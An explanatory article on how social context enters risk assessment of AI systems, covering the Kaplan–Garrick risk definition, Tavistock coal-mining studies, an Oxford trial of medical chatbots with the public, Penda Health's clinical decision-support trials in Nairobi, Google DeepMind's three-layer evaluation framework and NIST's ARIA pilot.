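# Social context in risk assessment for AI systems and large online platforms

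## What risk assessment is and what the social setting adds

Risk assessment means working out what could go wrong with an activity or technology, how likely it is and how bad it would be. Much of its formal method comes from nuclear power and other industries where accidents are rare and severe. Companies and regulators now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI) systems and to large online platforms such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. An assessment normally leads to mitigation, meaning any measure that lowers the likelihood or severity of harm, whether it changes the software, the product or the organisation around it.

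AI systems and platforms are particularly hard to assess because the same software is used in many settings. A language model may answer questions about medicines for a pharmacist who checks each reply and for a parent who has nobody else to ask. These settings differ in social context, which includes who uses or is affected by the system, for what purpose, in which institutions, and under which rules and incentives. Testing the software alone gives the same result for both settings. Two European Union laws, the Digital Services Act and the AI Act, also require certain companies to assess "systemic risk", a term that has a different meaning in each law.

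### Risk, hazard and harm

A definition in wide use comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. They split the question "what is the risk?" into three: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does happen? Each line of the answer is a triplet, made up of a scenario s, its probability p and a measure of the damage x. The risk is the whole list:

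R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

The National Research Council's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2014) uses this as its working definition and names the nuclear power industry and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as the method's main users.

To describe risk, Kaplan and Garrick preferred to rank scenarios by severity and plot the probability of suffering at least a given amount of damage. They rejected the common shorthand that risk is probability times consequence. Under that shorthand, a one-in-a-million chance of a thousand deaths equals a one-in-a-thousand chance of a single death, since both average 0.001 deaths, yet the two call for different preparations. The curve distinguishes rare disasters from frequent mishaps and can cover several kinds of damage at once, such as loss of life and property.

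Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a well-known assessment of nuclear accidents, had complained that any list of scenarios is finite and that the missing ones are the ones to fear. Kaplan and Garrick agreed, and added a category for everything the analyst has not thought of. The analyst estimates its probability from whatever evidence exists, including the fact that nothing in the category has happened yet. That fact carries some weight for a reactor design with decades of operation, but very little for a chatbot feature released last month.

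"On the Quantitative Definition of Risk" uses "probability" for a measure of a state of knowledge and "frequency" for the results of repeated trials. An assessor can therefore put a probability on an event with no track record, but the figure will depend on what the assessor knows. The paper gives the example of a man in Los Angeles who had a rattlesnake put in his mailbox. Because he didn't know about the snake, he would have seen no risk in reaching for his mail. Similarly, a company that has never seen the clinic where doctors use its model can miss risks there.

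Kaplan and Garrick also separated risk from hazard, which they defined as a source of danger. The ocean is a hazard, and crossing it is much riskier in a rowboat than in a liner. They wrote this as risk = hazard / safeguards, and counted awareness of a danger as a safeguard. For software, it helps to define a hazard more specifically as a state of a system that can lead to harm under some conditions. Harm is the damage that people, groups or institutions actually suffer. A chatbot that states the wrong dose of a drug is in a hazardous state, and harm follows if somebody takes that dose and it injures them. The chain of events from hazard to harm is a risk scenario.

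"The AI" can mean at least three things in such a chain. A model is the trained program that turns an input into an output. A system is the model plus the software around it, such as the interface, the filters and the databases it can search. A deployment is the system in use, by particular people for a particular purpose. The provider develops the model or system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, such as a hospital, uses it in its own work. *The Missing Variable* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) makes a similar distinction in safety engineering. Its example of an AI system is a pipeline that prepares an image, classifies it and returns a probability. An "AI-enabled" system contains such a pipeline and may also include human operators and ordinary equipment. Many of the safeguards in Kaplan and Garrick's equation are part of the deployment, where the provider may not be able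 to see them.

### Coal mining and the origin of "sociotechnical"

The idea that a technology and its social setting form one system goes back to research on British coal mining by the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London. Ken Bamforth, a former miner whom the Institute was training in industrial fieldwork, revisited his old colliery in South Yorkshire and reported an unusual way of working in a new seam. He and Eric Trist, a founding member of the Institute, studied the pit and published their findings in 1951.

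Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, later described the puzzle they faced. The newly nationalised industry was adding machinery, but productivity did not rise in step. Men were leaving for factory jobs, absenteeism among those who stayed averaged 20%, and disputes were frequent even though conditions of employment had improved. Before mechanisation, small groups of miners had taken responsibility for the whole cycle of getting coal and largely run themselves. The mechanised "longwall" method worked a much longer face with a much larger body of men spread over several shifts, in an organisation engineers had designed around what they believed the machines required. Managers broke the work into single tasks, assigned one man to each, and left coordination to supervisors, who became coercive.

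In the new seam, called the Haighmoor, the miners had proposed a different arrangement, in which groups swapped roles and shifts among themselves and needed little supervision. Trist recalled low absenteeism, few accidents and high productivity there, while conventional parts of the same pit had all the industry's usual problems. This evidence is only suggestive, because the technology differed as well as the organisation. Better control of the roof had made a shorter coal face possible in the Haighmoor.

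A later Tavistock study, *Alternative Work Organizations* by Trist, Higgin and colleagues, came closer to separating the two. It compared two longwall panels in the same seam at neighbouring pits, with the same cutting technology and the same set of jobs. On the conventional panel, 38 men worked in 14 groups, each with its own pay sheet and one main task. On the "composite" panel, 41 men shared a single pay sheet and rotated through tasks and shifts under their own scheme.

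| | Conventional panel | Composite panel |
|---|---|---|
| Output as a share of the panel's estimated potential | 78% | 95% |
| Absence as a share of possible shifts | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Production cycles behind schedule | 69% | 5% |
| Weeks of running without losing a cut | 12 | 65 |

The output figures are already adjusted for the conventional panel's poorer haulage. Much of the gap came from how the men were paid. Cuttermen were paid by the yard, so they did not mind leaving coal for the next group to dig out. Fillers were paid by the ton, so they set roof supports with little thought for the men who would have to move them. About a third of working time on the conventional panel went on tasks outside the production cycle, and most of that was work one group had made for another. Such work almost vanished on the composite panel, because whoever created it would share the consequences. Morale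 was also better there. When the roof was bad, the composite team could spread the strain, whereas on the conventional panel one or two groups bore all of it and could escape it only by staying away from work.

Trist and colleagues warned that they had compared only one pair of panels. They claimed to have found the direction of the effect, not its size, and expected the best conventional panels to outperform the weakest composite ones. Pay, rotation and self-management also changed together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. A second comparison partly addressed this by looking at two adjacent composite panels with the same pay agreement and equipment. The one with more rotation consistently extracted two to three percent more of the available coal.

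The machinery was nearly identical, so it cannot alone explain such different results. Trist concluded that economic performance and job satisfaction depend on the fit between people and equipment, and that neither can be designed well without the other. In the sense that comes from this work, a sociotechnical system is a technology together with the people, organisations, rules and routines that make it work and determine its effects.

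### Five abstraction errors

Computer science trains its students to use abstraction, which means describing a component by its inputs and outputs and ignoring everything else. Abstraction makes software reusable, but Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argued that it misleads researchers who try to build fair machine-learning tools. They argued that fairness is a property of a whole system, such as a court or an employer's hiring process, and that a tool inside that system cannot be fair on its own. They described five errors, which they call traps.

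| Trap | The error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Modelling only part of the system that produces the outcome | A bail-risk score comes with a guarantee of limited racial disparity, but judges follow the score only some of the time. |
| Portability | Moving a tool to a setting for which nobody designed it | A court adopts a score from another jurisdiction, where concerns about fairness are different. |
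| Formalism | Treating a mathematical formula as the full meaning of a social concept | Two sides judge the same criminal-risk score by two measures of fairness, and mathematics cannot choose between them. |
| Ripple effect | Ignoring how the tool changes the people and values around it | A sentencing score measures dangerousness, and rehabilitation loses ground as a purpose of punishment. |
| Solutionism | Assuming that the answer must be a technology | A court buys a tool to predict missed hearings without asking whether poverty is the reason people miss them. |

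The framing trap bears most directly on risk. A developer may prove that certain score thresholds keep racial disparity below some limit, but the proof assumes that the thresholds decide who is released. In most jurisdictions a judge decides, and if the judge overrides the score in some kinds of cases but not others, the guarantee can fail even if the software has no fault. Safety claims have the same weakness whenever harm depends on what a person does with a system's output.

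*Fairness and Abstraction* offers arguments and illustrations but does not measure how often the traps occur or how much damage they do. It also leaves developers with a conflict. A tool that takes full account of one court's habits will not transfer to the next court, yet general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and be part of many products, appeal commercially because they transfer everywhere. An assessor also cannot model the whole of society, and Selbst and colleagues concede that including everything would destroy the benefits of abstraction. They ask for a boundary that includes at least one social element as well as a technical one, and for a plain statement of which parts an evaluation covered. An accuracy score alone does not meet this modest standard.

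### How AI differs from coal-cutting machinery

*A sociotechnical system perspective on AI* (Kudina and van de Poel, 2024) starts from an account in which sociotechnical systems have three building blocks: technologies, human agents and institutions. Institutions here are social rules, from statutes to habits, not organisations. Traditional systems learn and adapt only through their human members; a coal-cutter, for example, does not change its behaviour in response to the men who use it. AI can be autonomous, interactive and adaptive, so van de Poel had earlier proposed two more building blocks. One is the artificial agent, which has no intentions but can adjust itself to inputs from its environment. The other is the technical rule, which governs how artificial agents interact with each other and with other technology, much as social rules govern people.

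Products differ in how adaptive they are. Many deployed models keep fixed parameters between updates, so "adaptive" describes the provider's release schedule better than the model's day-to-day behavior. Either way, the technical part of the system can change after the assessment, sometimes without any decision by the deployer, and p and x in the triplets can change with it.

The older blocks still matter. Kudina and van de Poel discuss an algorithm that a government agency uses to look for welfare fraud. Whether it treats people fairly depends partly on the algorithm, but also on things an audit of the code would not reveal: whether civil servants may depart from its advice, whether the agency cares more about finding fraud or avoiding false accusations, and whether citizens can appeal to someone independent.

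### An invented example: advice on dosage

In an invented example, a chatbot answers 10,000 questions about medicines and gives a wrong dose in 50 of them. In a clinic, staff catch 90% of the errors and act on the rest. When members of the public use the chatbot directly, they act on 60% of the errors. In both settings, one in five of the errors that people act on causes harm. The expected number of people harmed is the number of wrong answers, times the share that people act on, times one fifth.

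| Setting and measure | Wrong answers | Errors acted on | People who come to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, with staff checks | 50 | 5 | 1 |
| Direct public use | 50 | 30 | 6 |
| Direct public use, model's error rate halved | 25 | 15 | 3 |
| Direct public use, with a check that catches 90% of the errors people would act on | 50 | 3 | 0.6 |

The model has the same 0.5% error rate in the first two rows, so testing the model alone would not show the sixfold difference in expected harm. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, the hazard is constant and the deployment determines the probability of the scenario that ends in injury.

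Context also changes which mitigation works best. For direct public use, the check reduces harm far more than the better model does, and the provider would have to cut wrong answers by 90%, from 50 to 5, to match it. The clinic already has a check. Halving the model's errors there would lower the expected harm from 1 to 0.5, and a second check would do better only if it caught more than half of the errors the staff had missed, which are likely to be hard to spot.

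The ripple-effect trap is a reason to doubt the arithmetic's assumption that the factors are independent. Suppose the improved model makes the clinic's staff less watchful, so that they catch 70% of errors instead of 90%. Of 25 wrong answers, 7.5 now get through, and the expected harm rises to 1.5, leaving patients worse off even though the model has improved. The table also omits the harm a check does when it blocks correct advice, and what people would do if they had no chatbot. Kaplan and Garrick insisted that the alternative to a risky course needs its own risk analysis.

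There is some dispute over where context should enter the calculation. Flehmig and colleagues reviewed standards, textbooks and recent papers and found no risk formula with an explicit term for the interaction of people, technology and organisation. They propose multiplying the whole set of triplets by a "socio-technical alignment" factor between 0 and 2, where values below 1 mean the system is well matched and values above 1 mean a mismatch amplifies risk. Their case study, an AI tool that warns operators of hydrogen leaks during ship refuelling, is qualitative, and they leave open how to quantify staff training or safety culture. The gap they identify is also narrower than it sounds, because one formula in their review already contains terms for exposure and vulnerability, and the original triplets can include the setting in each scenario and its probability, as the dosage example does.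 A single multiplier scales every scenario equally and does not show which link in the chain a safeguard would break, but having to fill it in makes assessors consider context.

### Three meanings of "context"

People may mean different things when they say they have considered context. Engineers often mean a model's technical surroundings: the instructions and documents it receives with a question, the filters on its output, the tools it can use and the screen that displays its answer. For the dosage chatbot, a link to a current drug database is context in this sense.

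Researchers who study users take context to mean the people, including what they know, what they ask, whether they notice a mistake and what they do next. The 60% in the example is a fact about people, so testing without them would not reveal it. The third meaning covers the wider institutions, including staffing, pay, professional duties, complaint procedures, competition and law. The miners' pay sheets and the agency's attitude to false accusations of fraud belong here. The three meanings roughly correspond to three kinds of evaluation: tests of the model or system alone, tests with users, and studies of effects on institutions and society.

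The categories overlap. A warning on the screen is part of the technical surroundings, but it protects only the people who read it. A rule that a pharmacist must confirm every dose is institutional, but it catches errors only if the clinic employs enough pharmacists to follow it.

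## A test of medical advice: the model alone and the model with people

The dosage example used invented figures for how often people act on a chatbot's mistakes. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how much of a model's medical knowledge reaches the people who consult it. They asked members of the British public to work through a medical problem with a chatbot, then compared their answers with those the same model gave on its own.

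### The experiment

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain), and revised each one until they agreed on the right level of care. The five levels were self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department and an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions each scenario might indicate. The scenarios included irrelevant details about the patient's life, so participants had to work out what mattered.

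Between August and October 2024, the researchers randomly assigned the 1,298 participants to one of three models or to a control group. The models were GPT-4o, from OpenAI; Llama 3, whose parameters are public; and Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. People in the control group could use whatever they normally used at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each participant answered up to two scenarios, giving 600 answers per group.

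| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions a relevant condition in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer names a relevant condition | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
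| Participant chooses the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The control group named a relevant condition in a little under half of its answers, and its odds of doing so were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they judged the level of care, meaning where to go for help. About 43% of all answers to that question were right, against 20% for random guessing, and every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

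The fall from about 95% for the model alone to a third for people using it probably overstates how much the conversations reduced accuracy. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list, so longer answers had an advantage, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The comparison with the control group is fairer because people wrote the answers in both groups.

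### Where the information was lost

Some of the loss came from participants giving the model incomplete information. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each pairing of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out necessary information. Seven of those 16 participants mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or in reply to a question from the model.

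Participants also left out relevant conditions after the model had replied. A relevant condition came up in about two thirds of conversations but reached the final answer in only about one third. This is partly understandable, because the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation and only 34% of those suggestions were correct. Of the conditions participants wrote down, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random.

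The models were also inconsistent. Two participants described a subarachnoid haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. In another conversation, a model recommended both an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency line. Adam Mahdi, whose Oxford laboratory ran the study, said in Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that "people struggle to get useful advice" from models that have the knowledge. That fits the scores, but the transcripts suggest that some of the failures came from the models. Thirty transcripts are too few to show how common each kind of failure is.

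The ranking of the models also changed from stage to stage. Command R+ had the lowest score for naming conditions when tested without users. In conversation, it had the highest rate of mentioning a relevant condition, yet its users named the fewest relevant conditions on average. The margins of error overlap, so these results don't establish a true ranking, but a buyer who chose a model by its standalone score could easily have chosen wrongly.

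### Exam questions and simulated patients

Developers often rely on cheaper tests than an experiment with more than a thousand people. Bean and colleagues checked whether two such tests would have predicted their results. One used 236 questions on the relevant conditions from MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions. The models usually scored above the 60% pass mark, but their scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did with their help. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of the people using it got that scenario right.

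For the other test, the researchers replaced each participant with a copy of GPT-4o told to act as a patient with no medical knowledge. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations and chose the right level of care in 57.3%, both much more often than the real participants did. Their results were also far more uniform. In 26 of the 30 pairings of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose a wrong one.

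A simulation that overestimates people's accuracy could still be useful if its scores were lowest on the scenarios that real people found hardest. To test this, Bean and colleagues fitted a line relating simulated to real accuracy across the scenarios. A slope of 1 would mean that a ten-point difference between two scenarios in simulation went with a ten-point difference among people, and a slope of 0 would mean that simulated accuracy did not predict real accuracy. For the level of care, the slopes were 0.33, 0.31 and 0.20, which are low partly because nearly all the simulated scores were 0% or 100%. For naming conditions, the slopes were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01. With ten scenarios per model the estimates are imprecise, but they give no sign that a developer could have used simulated patients to predict which scenarios would go badly.

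Other researchers have found similar problems outside medicine. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulators gave more information at the start, objected less when something went wrong, and often rated the service more favourably than people did. A simulator that gives all its information at the start would not reproduce the omissions in the Oxford transcripts. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 simulators with real users in coding and writing, and also found a large gap. Simulation is still a quick way to compare many versions of a product, but someone has to check it against real people doing the same task before an assessor uses it to estimate risk to the public.

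### Would newer models do better?

The main objection to the Oxford results is their age. When the paper came out in February 2026, the data were more than a year old and OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with more capable models. The Decoder, a technology news site, added that the participants were following a script rather than feeling ill, that the models lacked the background instructions consumer chatbots normally have, and that none was a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. Bean and colleagues accepted that newer models would probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but thought it unclear whether users would benefit.

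A model could plausibly help people more by questioning them as a doctor does, which would recover many of the missing symptoms, and by putting the most likely condition first, which would make the final choice easier. Higher exam scores are poor evidence that models now do either, since exam scores did not predict the original results.

Tests of newer systems in 2026 have mostly left people out. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* covered a consumer product that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Clinicians wrote 60 cases, and the researchers varied details such as the patient's race and whether relatives played down the symptoms, which gave 960 responses. The product recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. It recognised strokes, but told some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, to see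 someone within 24 to 48 hours. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) partly repeated this test with five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one condition the models received messages worded as a patient might write them, without a multiple-choice format, and the format affected the measured failures. Neither study measured what people would have typed or done next, so they don't answer the Oxford question for current models.

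### The same model in Nairobi clinics

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, used GPT-4o differently, to check the work of clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a year's internship and provide much of Kenya's primary care. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool, called AI Consult, and its effects. AI Consult reads the patient's record each time the clinician finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis, and returns a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert before continuing but can leave the decision unchanged.

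From January 30 to April 18, 2025, Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The first month was an introductory period, and in March Penda began a campaign to get staff to use the tool. The two groups of clinicians handled 39,579 visits, slightly fewer than the 39,849 in the paper's abstract. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the written records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits, without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

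| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction during the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Ordering tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (not significant) | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% (not significant) | 12.7% |

The reductions are relative to colleagues without the tool. During the campaign, the tool averted about one treatment error in every 14 visits. Together with the relative reduction in treatment errors, this implies that the raters found a treatment error in more than half of the visits without the tool. Few of these errors led to illness that patients noticed within days. In follow-up calls eight days later, 4.3% of patients in the group without the tool and 3.8% in the group with it said they were not feeling better. That difference could easily be chance, and about 60% of patients gave no answer.

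The error figures also warrant caution. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only modestly more often than they would have by chance. The raters saw only the records, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may be in the documentation rather than the care.

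### The model or the way Penda introduced it

Penda had tried an earlier version in which clinicians pressed a button to ask for advice, but they used it in only about 60% of visits. The new version ran automatically. Penda first considered having it check the record only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take it back. Penda also relaxed the alerts about incomplete histories, which had been going off too often, and cut the response time to under three seconds. It decided against slower reasoning models because late advice would be useless. A model that gave better medical answers could therefore have been a worse choice for the clinic if it took too long to respond.

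The campaign in March added individual coaching, scores that showed clinicians how they compared with their peers, and a respected colleague at each clinic to promote the tool. Managers also taught staff to write their notes during the visit, since some had been finishing them after the patient had collected the medicine.

AI Consult ran silently for the control group, so Penda could see which alerts those clinicians would have received. At the start, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert. Later the share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool but stayed at 40% in the control group. One infant with low oxygen died during the introductory month after the model had produced red alerts recommending oxygen. Korom and colleagues could not determine whether the clinician saw them, because the software was not yet displaying red alerts reliably.

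This is good evidence that the model's output had little effect until staff saw it and acted on it. It is weaker evidence that the coaching helped, because the software improved and clinicians gained practice over the same weeks, and no group received coaching without the model. An earlier Penda system based on fixed rules, together with other quality work, had raised adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year, so the organisation could improve a lot without a language model.

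A later trial partly separates the tool's effect from the campaign's. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested AI Consult at 16 Penda clinics from April to July 2025, with no added incentives to use it. The tool still improved the notes, and the odds that reviewers agreed with the recorded treatment plan were 1.71 times higher. Some of the benefit evidently does not depend on a campaign, although Penda's usual audits and feedback continued.

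The trial's main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms, emergency care and death. Treatment failed for 2.2% of the 4,693 patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the 4,654 whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the margin of error ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher. Agweyu and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, so its results cannot be used to distinguish a modest benefit from none.

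Their expert panel also reviewed 1,000 outputs with red alerts and judged 918 mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the clinician's choice was unjustified in 716 cases. Responding to an alert can make a large difference to an individual patient. A clinical officer named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had led her to refer an infant whose heart defect she would otherwise have missed.

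### From medical advice to other risks

Both settings used GPT-4o, but they differed in the users' training, the model's task, its instructions and the measure of success. This was not a controlled comparison, so we can't tell which difference made the Nairobi results better. Both settings do show that a model's accuracy is a poor guide to how likely its errors, or its good advice, are to reach a patient.

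The effect may not go in the same direction for other risks. Information lost in conversation makes the model less useful to someone who wants help with an illness. If the user were trying to build a weapon, the same loss would make the model less dangerous, so a test of the model alone would overstate the risk.

These studies also do not establish the size of the harm. The Oxford participants were not ill, so their mistakes injured nobody, and Penda's patients had too few serious outcomes for a firm comparison. Simulations for the later Nairobi trial suggested that detecting a modest change in hospital admissions or deaths would take more than 100,000 patients. Trials with users are therefore most informative about frequent, moderate harms. An assessor still has to use scenarios to estimate the harm from rare disasters.

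## Evaluation in three layers: Google DeepMind's framework and the NIST pilot

The medical advice experiment showed that a model's test score can be a poor guide to what happens when people use the model. Assessors therefore still have to decide which other tests to run. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, proposed a framework for making that choice for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video. The framework sorts evaluations into three layers, each covering more of the system's surroundings than the last.

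| Layer | What evaluators study | Methods | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model, its training data, its filters and its outputs | Fixed tests (benchmarks), human ratings of outputs, adversarial testing | Whether anyone will misuse the capability, believe the output or come to harm |
| Human interaction | People using the system, and how well they do with it | Behavioural experiments, user research, monitoring of real use | Effects on society, the economy or the environment at large scale |
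| Systemic impact | Institutions, markets, society and the natural environment | Staged releases and pilot studies, impact assessments, forecasts and simulations | Direct effects before release, and often the cause of an effect after it |

The medical advice experiment was a human interaction evaluation. Weidinger and colleagues held that this layer always needs human participants, and in 2023 they considered simulated participants too new a method to support product decisions. Evaluators also have to compare groups of users, because a system that works well on average can still fail some groups. Some effects, such as growing social isolation, may appear only after frequent use, so a single session would not reveal them.

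The layers overlap. Adversarial testing, in which people or programs try to make a system misbehave, normally measures capability. If evaluators also record how much effort an attempt took, the test also provides information about human interaction, because effort deters some people who would misuse the system. Weidinger and colleagues expected evaluators to work on all the layers at once.

### Misinformation at each layer

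Weidinger and colleagues used misinformation to show how the layers differ. At the capability layer, an evaluator measures how often a system makes factual errors. Whether those errors deceive anyone depends on who uses the system, for what, and whether the product labels synthetic content clearly. An evaluator has to study those things with people. Wider effects, such as a loss of trust in the media, depend on how people share information and on whether fact-checkers and other trusted sources exist.

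One incident in Google DeepMind's catalogue of harms involves all three layers. An AI-generated image circulated widely on Twitter, several news outlets falsely reported an explosion at the Pentagon, and the US stock market briefly fell. A capability test could show that an image generator will produce such a picture, and an experiment could measure how many viewers believe it. Neither would show that newsrooms would report the explosion as fact or that investors would react. The possible mitigations also differ. The provider can block the image, a social network can label it, and a newsroom can check it before publishing.

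At each layer the evaluator has to turn a broad idea like "misinformation" into something measurable, and the measure can fail to capture that idea. Weidinger and colleagues cite a test of harmful stereotyping that measured how strongly a model associated certain pairs of words. Some of the pairs were harmless, such as "Norwegian" and "salmon", so a high score did not necessarily mean that the model was prejudiced. They also cite a 1980 experiment as showing that repeated exposure to AI content makes it more persuasive up to a point. That experiment can't have involved generative AI, so their claim assumes that the effect carries over.

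### What evaluators were testing in 2023

The Google DeepMind team also collected every safety evaluation of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of up to 10 October 2023. Most belonged to the capability layer, and few covered human interaction or systemic impact. Three quarters of the evaluations tested text, four evaluations tested audio and none tested video, even though one study the team cites had found that people believe synthetic misinformation more readily in video than in text.

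Coverage also varied by type of harm, with the largest gaps in leaks of private or dangerous information, threats to human autonomy, and socioeconomic and environmental harm. Representation harms, such as stereotyping or leaving out certain groups, had 83 evaluations, but 60 of these covered only text. Fourteen tested links between occupation and binary gender, and six of those tested nothing else. Despite the number of evaluations, few covered age, religion, disability or social class.

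The imbalance exists partly because developers can easily reuse capability tests. OpenAI adapted a 2019 test of sentiment bias for its GPT-3 model. DeepMind then expanded the set of prompts for its Gopher model, and Google drew on that set to test PaLM 2 for toxic language. A study of how nurses use a system in one hospital is much harder to reuse because staff and routines differ between hospitals.

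These counts describe published work in 2023 and leave out any tests companies ran in private. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) still described risk calculations as "heavily and narrowly reliant on model evaluations", but they cited the 2023 survey and did not repeat the count. The Nairobi clinic trials and the comparisons of simulated with real users are more recent examples of work at the human interaction layer, but they don't show what share of all evaluations now involves people.

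### The NIST framework and its Map function

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards, released a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues (2026) summarise its four functions in *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems*. An organisation governs risk by assigning oversight and accountability, maps the context and the people with a stake in the system, measures the likelihood and impact of risks, and manages them through controls and monitoring.

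Social context enters mainly through the Map function. A clinic using the hypothetical dosage chatbot would record who reads and checks the answers, what happens when staff are busy, and which patients could come to harm. A company offering the chatbot directly to the public would have no staff check to record. The clinic should then measure how many errors its staff miss, and the company should measure how many errors its customers act on.

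The framework applies to any sector, and because it is voluntary, each organisation decides how thoroughly to describe its own context. The people doing this know the setting, but they may also have reasons to leave out awkward facts. In December 2026, NIST (2026) published a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"), which keeps the same four functions.

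### The design of the ARIA pilot

In spring 2024 NIST launched the Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme to put the Measure function of its AI Risk Management Framework into practice. According to NIST's *AI Evaluations* (2024), one aim is to close the gaps that make it hard to generalise from test results to the real world. The plan for the pilot, ARIA 0.1, cites Weidinger and colleagues, and the pilot's tests resemble their first two layers. In model testing, an evaluator sends the application a fixed set of prompts. In red teaming, people try to make it break its rules. In field testing, people use it for an ordinary purpose. The pilot did not test for effects on institutions or society.

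*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications, each of which attempted one or more of three tasks. NIST chose each task as a harmless proxy for a more serious risk.

| Scenario | What the application should do | Risk it stands for | Example from the scripted tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Discuss a series without giving away the plot | Release of private, proprietary or dangerous information | A viewer of *Friends* wants the plot, but nothing after a certain episode |
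| Meal Planner | Suggest food that fits the user's diet and preferences | Harm from personalisation, such as bias | A cook wants hamburgers and hot dogs for someone with coeliac disease |
| Pathfinder | Give accurate travel advice | False information stated with confidence | A traveller going to Baltimore asks how a friend's wheelchair changes the best route |

In the full report on the pilot, NIST (2025) defines context as a combination of users, goals, tasks, resources and the technical, physical, social, cultural and organisational environment. The pilot varied only some of these. Field testers chose their own programmes, meals and trips, and could exchange as many messages as they liked. But they worked in a test environment with written instructions, so the employers, budgets and colleagues that shape real use were missing.

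NIST used the term "guardrail" for a rule about what an application may tell the user. An application broke a guardrail if it released something it should withhold or withheld something it should release. A TV application that refused to discuss anything would therefore fail. This is useful because the same application would pass a test that counted only forbidden outputs.

Using harmless stand-ins let NIST recruit people for adversarial tests without exposing them to dangerous material, but it also changed the context. Someone trying to extract the ending of a sitcom has less reason to persist than someone trying to steal personal data, and less skill than a professional criminal. An application's success at protecting spoilers is therefore only weak evidence that it could protect sensitive information.

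### How the index combines the measurements

After the tests, seven annotators labelled 508 dialogues, and the testers answered questionnaires. NIST combined the labels and answers in its Contextual Robustness Index. "Contextual robustness" means a system's ability to keep performing well in a variety of real-world settings. In the pilot, the index covered only validity and reliability, roughly whether an application consistently did what it was supposed to do.

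Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, describe the arithmetic, which works upwards from single answers to one score:

1. Convert every label and questionnaire answer to a number from 0 to 10, where a higher number means more risk.
2. Summarise the answers to each question, and then the questions answered by each group, which is either annotators or testers. To combine the questions, NIST took the median for the field testers and the mean for the red teamers and all the annotators.
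3. For red teaming and for field testing, average the annotators' score and the testers' score. Model testing has only annotators.
4. Take the highest of the three results as the overall score.

If M is the score from model testing, and R and F are the scores from red teaming and field testing, with subscripts a for annotators and t for testers, then

score = max{M, (Rₐ + Rₜ)/2, (Fₐ + Fₜ)/2}

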